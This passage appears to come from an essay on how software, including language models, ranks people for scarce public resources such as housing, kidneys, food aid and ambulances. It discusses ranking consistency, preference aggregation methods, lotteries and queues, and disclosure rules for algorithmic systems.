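Much more capable models have since replaced all of these and may well be more consistent. People aren't very consistent either. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that disagreement and hesitation are pervasive when people decide who should receive a transplant, even in controlled experiments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) adds that individuals' answers are often unstable. But a single model could rank applicants in many cities, so its inconsistencies could affect far more people than those of a caseworker, who handles only her own clients.

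### What is the model optimising?

A model's answers may not amount to an objective. If a model prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A, it can't be maximising any score, because A would have to score higher than itself. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count such circles to test consistency. Among 30 households there are 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A model with 112 circular groups gets a consistency score of 1 − 112/1,120, or 0.9.

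They also measured how similar the rankings were from one run to the next. This is a separate test, because software that shuffled the households at random and kept that order throughout a run would never produce a circle, but its next ranking would be unrelated to the first.

They tested three small models on the St. Louis data and on emergency hospital patients. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets, while Qwen had the most stable rankings in all four but the most circles in three. An office choosing between them would have to decide whether avoiding circles or keeping rankings stable mattered more. The share of groups that were circular stayed about the same as the lists grew. If the models had struggled only with close calls, that share should have fallen, because most households on a long list are far apart.

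A ranking method has to break each circle somewhere, so a household's place can depend on how it does so. Even if every group does equally well on average, Pokharel and colleagues see this as a failure of procedural justice, which requires treating people by a consistent process. Software that ranked households alphabetically would pass both of their tests, which, as they note, can't detect a model that is consistently biased.

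If a language model's answers are consistent, an analyst can fit a score to them and treat it as the model's objective, but the score describes past answers and doesn't guarantee similar ones in future. Developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and neither goal is about who should be housed. An office can write an objective into the model's instructions, such as choosing whoever is most likely to die on the street. Auditors can then test the answers against that objective, but the office can't assume that the model follows it.

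### Checking a decision and accepting it

Suppose a council publishes a formula under which people need 8 points for a home, and a mother scores 7. She can check the addition and see that one more month without a home would have given her the eighth point. A researcher can run last year's applications through the formula to see who tends to fall just short, and a court can repeat the test and get the same answer. A caseworker's decision would be hard to check in these ways, and a language model might give the mother a different answer each time she asked.

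Publishing the weights lets applicants adjust their answers. Björkegren and colleagues note that officials who expect this may set weights that differ from their real priorities. The published weights would then partly reflect how easy each fact is to fake.

The formula also gives no reason why a month without a home should count for more than her daughter's asthma. Telling the mother that she scored 7 explains the decision but doesn't justify it. The council could reply that people who have been homeless for longer are more likely to die, and she could ask for the evidence. Even if the evidence is good, she may still think that a sick child should come first, and running the software again won't resolve that disagreement.

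A caseworker can listen to an applicant and give a reason that fits her situation, but the applicant can't be sure that it's the real reason or that the next person will hear the same one. PROGRESA combined a formula with human discretion to a limited extent. After software scored the households, staff presented the list of eligible households at a meeting in each community, and a few households changed category as a result. Residents could challenge who was on the list, but the definition of poverty was already set in the formula.

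## Who should set the objective?

PROGRESA left officials to decide what counts as poor, but that decision could instead go to elected bodies, experts who publish their methods, or the people the system affects. Some critics argue that, for many decisions about individuals, nobody should write an objective for software to pursue.

### Elected bodies and the agencies they direct

In 2016 Amazon was using cost to choose which American neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery, and an investigation found that White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a chosen neighbourhood. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) asks how much of that gap the company should have to correct. He argues that scholars can produce a definition of fairness to support almost any answer, so the question belongs to democratic politics, which for him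 includes public debate as well as elections. The argument is stronger for a public service such as an ambulance service, because patients can't switch to a competitor as shoppers can, so the power to vote out the people in charge matters more.

The main weakness of this answer is that elected bodies often don't make the decision. They may prefer to leave their aims vague, sometimes for good reasons, and then buy software that needs precise ones. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that agencies often fail to notice that buying such a system means letting its developer make policy. An agency can borrow a scale that has already been through a democratic process, as crime harm indexes borrow sentencing guidelines, but the scale's makers had a different purpose.

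Politicians who do want to choose may not know how. Narayanan revives the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that officials can't rank values in the abstract, because how much of one thing they would give up for another depends on the options available. In his view, they find out what they value by choosing between policies. A councillor who can't say how many town calls a village call is worth may still know that she prefers splitting the night crews to keeping them in the centre. In the earlier example, that choice commits her to a weight of at least 1.5 on village calls. Analysts could therefore show councillors several complete plans, work out the weights their choice implies, and ask whether they accept the results of applying those weights elsewhere.

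An elected body can also neglect people who have few votes. Narayanan notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular with the American public. He thinks reformers should try to change public opinion instead of quietly building their values into technical definitions, because people will resist once they notice. This is sound advice about legitimacy, but public opinion may change too slowly to help a poor district before the next flood.

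### Experts who publish their methods

Publishing a method lets people object before anyone uses it. An American proposal for allocating kidneys, the LYFT score, would have ranked patients by how many years of life a transplant was predicted to add. Critics pointed out that patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would be more likely to get a transplant, which would weaken the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys. The predictions were also poor, as the model was wrong about which of two patients would live longer about 32% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, both objections contributed to the proposal's rejection.

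Experts can also measure values that politicians would rather not discuss. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan describes, asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, so a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention before trial. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people. It was the researchers who decided to apply these answers to pretrial detention. The respondents were choosing between two harms to themselves, whereas a court jails one person to protect another. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be jailed for crimes they haven't committed would not accept detention just because it prevents more harm than it causes.

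The weakness of this answer is that experts lack the authority to choose the goal, and publishing their method doesn't give it to them. A published method can still go unnoticed by nearly everyone it affects. Narayanan says that the move to algorithms in organ transplantation has favoured utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, over other considerations, apparently without much public awareness or debate.

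### From paired comparisons to weights

Most people can say which of two patients they would help, even if they can't say how much weight a patient's age should have. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) turned such choices into weights for a kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. Software selects the swaps using weights that committees often set in ways outsiders can't follow.

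The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age came up most often, with 80 people for considering it and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each of these three attributes two possible values, making eight imaginary patients. They then showed another 289 people all 28 possible pairs and asked which patient in each should get a single kidney, which produced 8,092 answers.

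To turn the answers into numbers, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ and assumes that

probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In one illustration, 100 people compare each pair of three patients. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, while b beats c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be set to 1. Software then finds the scores for b and c that best fit all the answers, which are 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict that a beats b 64% of the time and c 71% of the time, and that b beats c 59% of the time. The match isn't perfect because two adjustable numbers can't reproduce all three percentages.

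The eight imaginary kidney patients received these scores.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
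| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

These scores describe how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not the value of saving each. Software that maximised the total score would save one patient from the top row rather than four from the second, since 4 × 0.236 is only 0.94. Respondents were never asked to compare one life with several. Freedman and colleagues therefore had the software maximise the number of transplants and use the scores only to choose between equally large sets of transplants.

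The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, every type of patient had about the same chance of a match, but with them the software matched patients in the top row nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Almost all of the change was among patients who are hard to match because of their blood type, such as those with type O. When the researchers replaced the scores with numbers between 1 and 0.993 in the same order, the results hardly changed, so only the order mattered. That will often be true when scores are used to break ties, but not when a system uses them to trade one patient against several.

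### One model for each person

Lee and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with a real organisation and kept people's views separate for longer. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. On a busy day each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place. 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because staff often chose whatever was convenient. Sending more food to poorer areas would mean longer drives.

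The researchers recruited 23 people from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, the date they last received a donation and five other factors. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. Participants could also write down weights directly, compare the decisions each version would produce, and choose the version that represented them better. Fifteen people completed all the individual sessions in the year-long project.

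For each donation, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda voting rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another b, c, a, then b wins with three points, a gets two and c gets one. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved their view of how fair the procedure was.

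The people who ate the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that pantry staff could speak for them. All but one of the participants were White, and 14 of the 16 who answered questions about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. The method can represent participants' views, but the people with the most at stake here depended on others to represent them.

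### A test on invented people

Aid agencies may soon face the same problem on a far larger scale. Nowak (2026) reports in *AllotNet* that official development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025. He argues that if software must decide who gets help first, its rule should reflect the judgement of many cultures. His model is meant to learn from people around the world who work through dilemmas about humanitarian aid. It rates each option on seven ethical criteria and blends eight sets of weights differently for each participant, based on factors such as country and language.

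Nobody has yet trained Nowak's model on real moral judgements. He tested it by generating 104 million responses from imaginary people whose values he had fixed in advance, and checking whether the model could recover those values. It passed all sixteen checks, though he says that two were weaker than their titles suggest. Testing on imaginary people is a sensible way to find faults in the software, because real moral judgements have no known correct answers to check against. But real people's values may not take the form he gave to the imaginary people's values. He is also withholding the names of the seven criteria until 2030 to stop future participants tailoring their answers, so nobody outside the project can yet judge whether they are the right criteria.

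Participants also don't decide how the planner attached to the model weighs need against cost. The planner estimates how much of a household's need each aid package would meet, weighted by the criteria, and divides by the package's cost. Suppose a package would meet 6 units of need for $300 in one household and 4 units for $100 in another. The planner would rank the second household higher because its package meets twice as much need per dollar. Even if participants agreed that the first household's need matters more, the queue would still favour the household that costs less to help. Nowak's software builds a queue for a person to review and never rejects anyone, but when the money runs out, a place near the back of the queue has much the same effect as a rejection.

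### What happens when the answers are added up

The wording of a question can change the answer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of respondents chose it over a gamble. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when it was described as letting 400 people die. If an agency built weights from either set of answers, the weights would reflect its own phrasing as well as people's values. Freedman and colleagues reversed the position of the patients on the screen for half of their respondents to guard against a similar effect. But they had given age as an example when asking which attributes mattered, and they admit that this probably increased the number of people who named it.

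Robertson et al. interviewed 27 parents and people who had helped parents through school enrolment, and found that the format for stating preferences limits what participants can contribute. A parent who ranks five schools, for example, can't use the ranking to say that all five need more money. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the same kind of case to argue that collecting individual preferences may even hold back distributive justice.

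Comparisons also record how many people prefer something, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 90 people in a town and 10 in a village vote on where to park the night ambulance, and everyone chooses their own area. If the town's score is 1, the village's will be 0.11. Software that picks the higher score will park the ambulance in the town every night. The townspeople may each save two minutes while the villagers lose any chance of surviving a cardiac arrest, but the votes would be the same if the stakes were equal.

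A voting rule that takes account of full rankings can protect a minority better, but it can also pass over the majority's first choice, and removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose 60 models in a food scheme rank the pantries A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda rule, B wins by 140 points to 120, although most of the models rank A first. If C closes for the day and drops off the list, A beats B by 60 points to 40. Nowak cites work showing that a single Bradley–Terry score, fitted to the choices of people who hold different principles, amounts to a Borda count and can give the top rank to an option that harms a minority.

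Averaging can also produce a rule that many respondents don't support. Suppose half of them think drinking should not affect who gets a kidney, and the other half would always put heavy drinkers last. If two patients differ only in how much they drink, the first half split their votes evenly and the second half all choose the light drinker. He wins 75% of the votes, and the heavy drinker gets a third of the light drinker's score. These scores reflect both views, but when software uses them to break ties, the heavy drinker loses every time, as the second half wanted. A lottery that gave the light drinker a 75% chance would be closer to an even split between the two views.

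Nowak keeps several sets of weights instead of averaging them, so the disagreement stays visible. Someone still has to choose among them, because his planner scores households with a single set.

### Refusing to optimise

All of these answers assume that there should be an objective. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimisation, a widespread kind of system, should be presumed illegitimate. They define it as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers risk scores for defendants. It excludes maps used to choose which streets police patrol, because they aren't used to make decisions about individuals, and hand-written points systems, because they don't use machine learning.

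*Against Predictive Optimization* argues that these systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. Predicting who will drop out of college doesn't show which students a tutor could help. A model can also become less accurate when an agency uses it in a new place. In some places that use an American pre-trial tool, defendants commit violent crimes at less than a tenth of the rate in the data behind the tool, so judges there detain too many people. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. COMPAS, which uses 137 facts about each defendant, predicts reoffending about as well as a simple formula that uses two. Giving people a proper appeal takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

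Wang and colleagues gathered 387 articles, reports and web pages and chose eight important systems, including COMPAS and tools for lending, hiring and child protection. They found some evidence for each of their seven objections in every system, though in many cases it was partial or circumstantial. They don't conclude that every such system is wrong, but they want developers to have to answer 27 questions before using one, so that campaigners no longer have to prove harm case by case.

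Caseworkers and judges also predict badly, and their decisions can be hard to appeal, so the objections alone don't show that an agency should return the decisions to them. Wang and colleagues accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Their case is strongest when the state imposes a burden such as jail, since it can choose not to jail anyone on the basis of a forecast. It is weaker when the state has 20 homes for 100 people, because 80 people will go without a home whatever method it uses.

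Narayanan, who co-wrote that paper, has since widened the criticism. COMPAS became notorious because it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Even if it had treated the two groups alike, he argues, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit, and a test for bias doesn't address that objection. He thinks bias tests miss problems in hiring too, where one video tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits but, as far as he knows, have not let outsiders check that the products work.

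He is right that equal treatment by a system with the wrong goal is not worth much. But comparing groups can reveal that a goal is wrong, as it did when the goal was to predict health spending.

### Lotteries, queues and categories

One replacement that Wang and colleagues suggest is a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance. A council that uses one doesn't have to claim to know who deserves help more when nobody can tell. But it may leave more people on the street than a prediction would, depending on how good the prediction is. Suppose 30 of the 100 applicants for those 20 homes will end up on the street without one. A lottery will house about 6 of the 30. If using a weak model would house 9 of them, a council might accept three more people on the street in return for a process everyone can understand. If a good assessment would house 18, drawing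 lots would be much harder to justify.

Nobody proposes a lottery for ambulances, because a caller with chest pain and a caller with a sprained ankle shouldn't have equal chances, and a dispatcher can tell them apart in a minute. First-come-first-served fails too if the caller with the sprained ankle rings first, though it does let people check their own place in the queue. When everyone has the same need and it gets worse with time, as with villages waiting for water, a queue also sends help first to those who have gone without for longest. But that works only if people join the queue when their need begins. A housing list that opens online at nine in the morning rewards those who heard about it and have a fast connection.

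The objection about urgent need therefore rules out a pure lottery or queue where urgency is easy to recognise. An agency can still serve the urgent cases first and use a lottery or queue for the rest, but this divides cases into categories, and the agency has to decide which cases count as urgent.

Wang and colleagues admire the categories that American officials used for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Old people came early because age predicts death from the disease. Health workers came early partly because of their exposure and partly because many people felt they had earned it, a reason unrelated to predicting deaths. People could see when their turn would come and argue about the order. But Narayanan mentions a study arguing that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives than starting with the oldest.

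Categories also give groups a reason to lobby. Moon and Guha show what happens to people at the margin when an agency works through categories in strict order. If the places run out partway through a category of 50 people, each person added to a higher category lowers the chance of a place for everyone in the category of 50 by two percentage points. A well-organised group that gets moved to a higher category therefore takes places from people who may never learn why their chances fell.

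### What agencies have to disclose

People who didn't set an objective can challenge it only if they know what it is. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that. Developers of high-risk systems must record what a system is designed to optimise for, the reasons for their main design choices, and the system's accuracy. They prepare this documentation for regulators, so residents may never see it. The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, and software that prioritises emergency call-outs. Maps for directing patrols don't appear to be on it. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, including who it affects, what could harm them and how staff will supervise it. They don't have to defend the objective against alternatives. None of these duties applies in 2026, because an amending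 law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In Britain, government policy requires central departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in important decisions. On the standard form, departments describe each tool's purpose, benefits and performance. A department can answer that a tool helps staff to prioritise cases without saying how it weighs one case against another. Police forces and local councils, which run many allocation systems, can choose whether to take part. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to assess high-impact AI before using it, including its purpose and expected benefits. It doesn't bind the cities and counties that send out most patrols and ambulances. Under these rules, an agency is more likely to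 have to explain what its software is for than why one person's need counts for more than another's.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has published much more than most agencies about its Family Screening Tool, which since August 2016 has scored families when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to a hotline. In a 2017 report, the tool's developers wrote that it predicts whether a child will go into care within two years if the county investigates the family, and whether someone will report the child again within two years if the county doesn't. They gave accuracy figures of 77% and 73% and compared them to a mammogram's. They later found that these estimates were too optimistic.

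The county discloses the tool's target clearly. Any reader can see that the tool predicts placement in care, which is a decision by the authorities, and not abuse itself. Parents can then point out that a high score may bring a family more scrutiny and so make a placement more likely. But the county's justification for the target is weak, because accuracy is no reason to choose placement as the thing to predict. The county also commissioned an ethical review, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that the review's analysis covers only predictive accuracy.

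The county says it sought the community's views, including at six meetings about the project. But according to the same analysis, no official document shows that the county considered or rejected what affected families told researchers in a 2019 study. That study came too late to influence the original design, though the county could have responded to it since. A fuller record would include how many families the county is willing to investigate needlessly to find one child in danger, and who chose that number.
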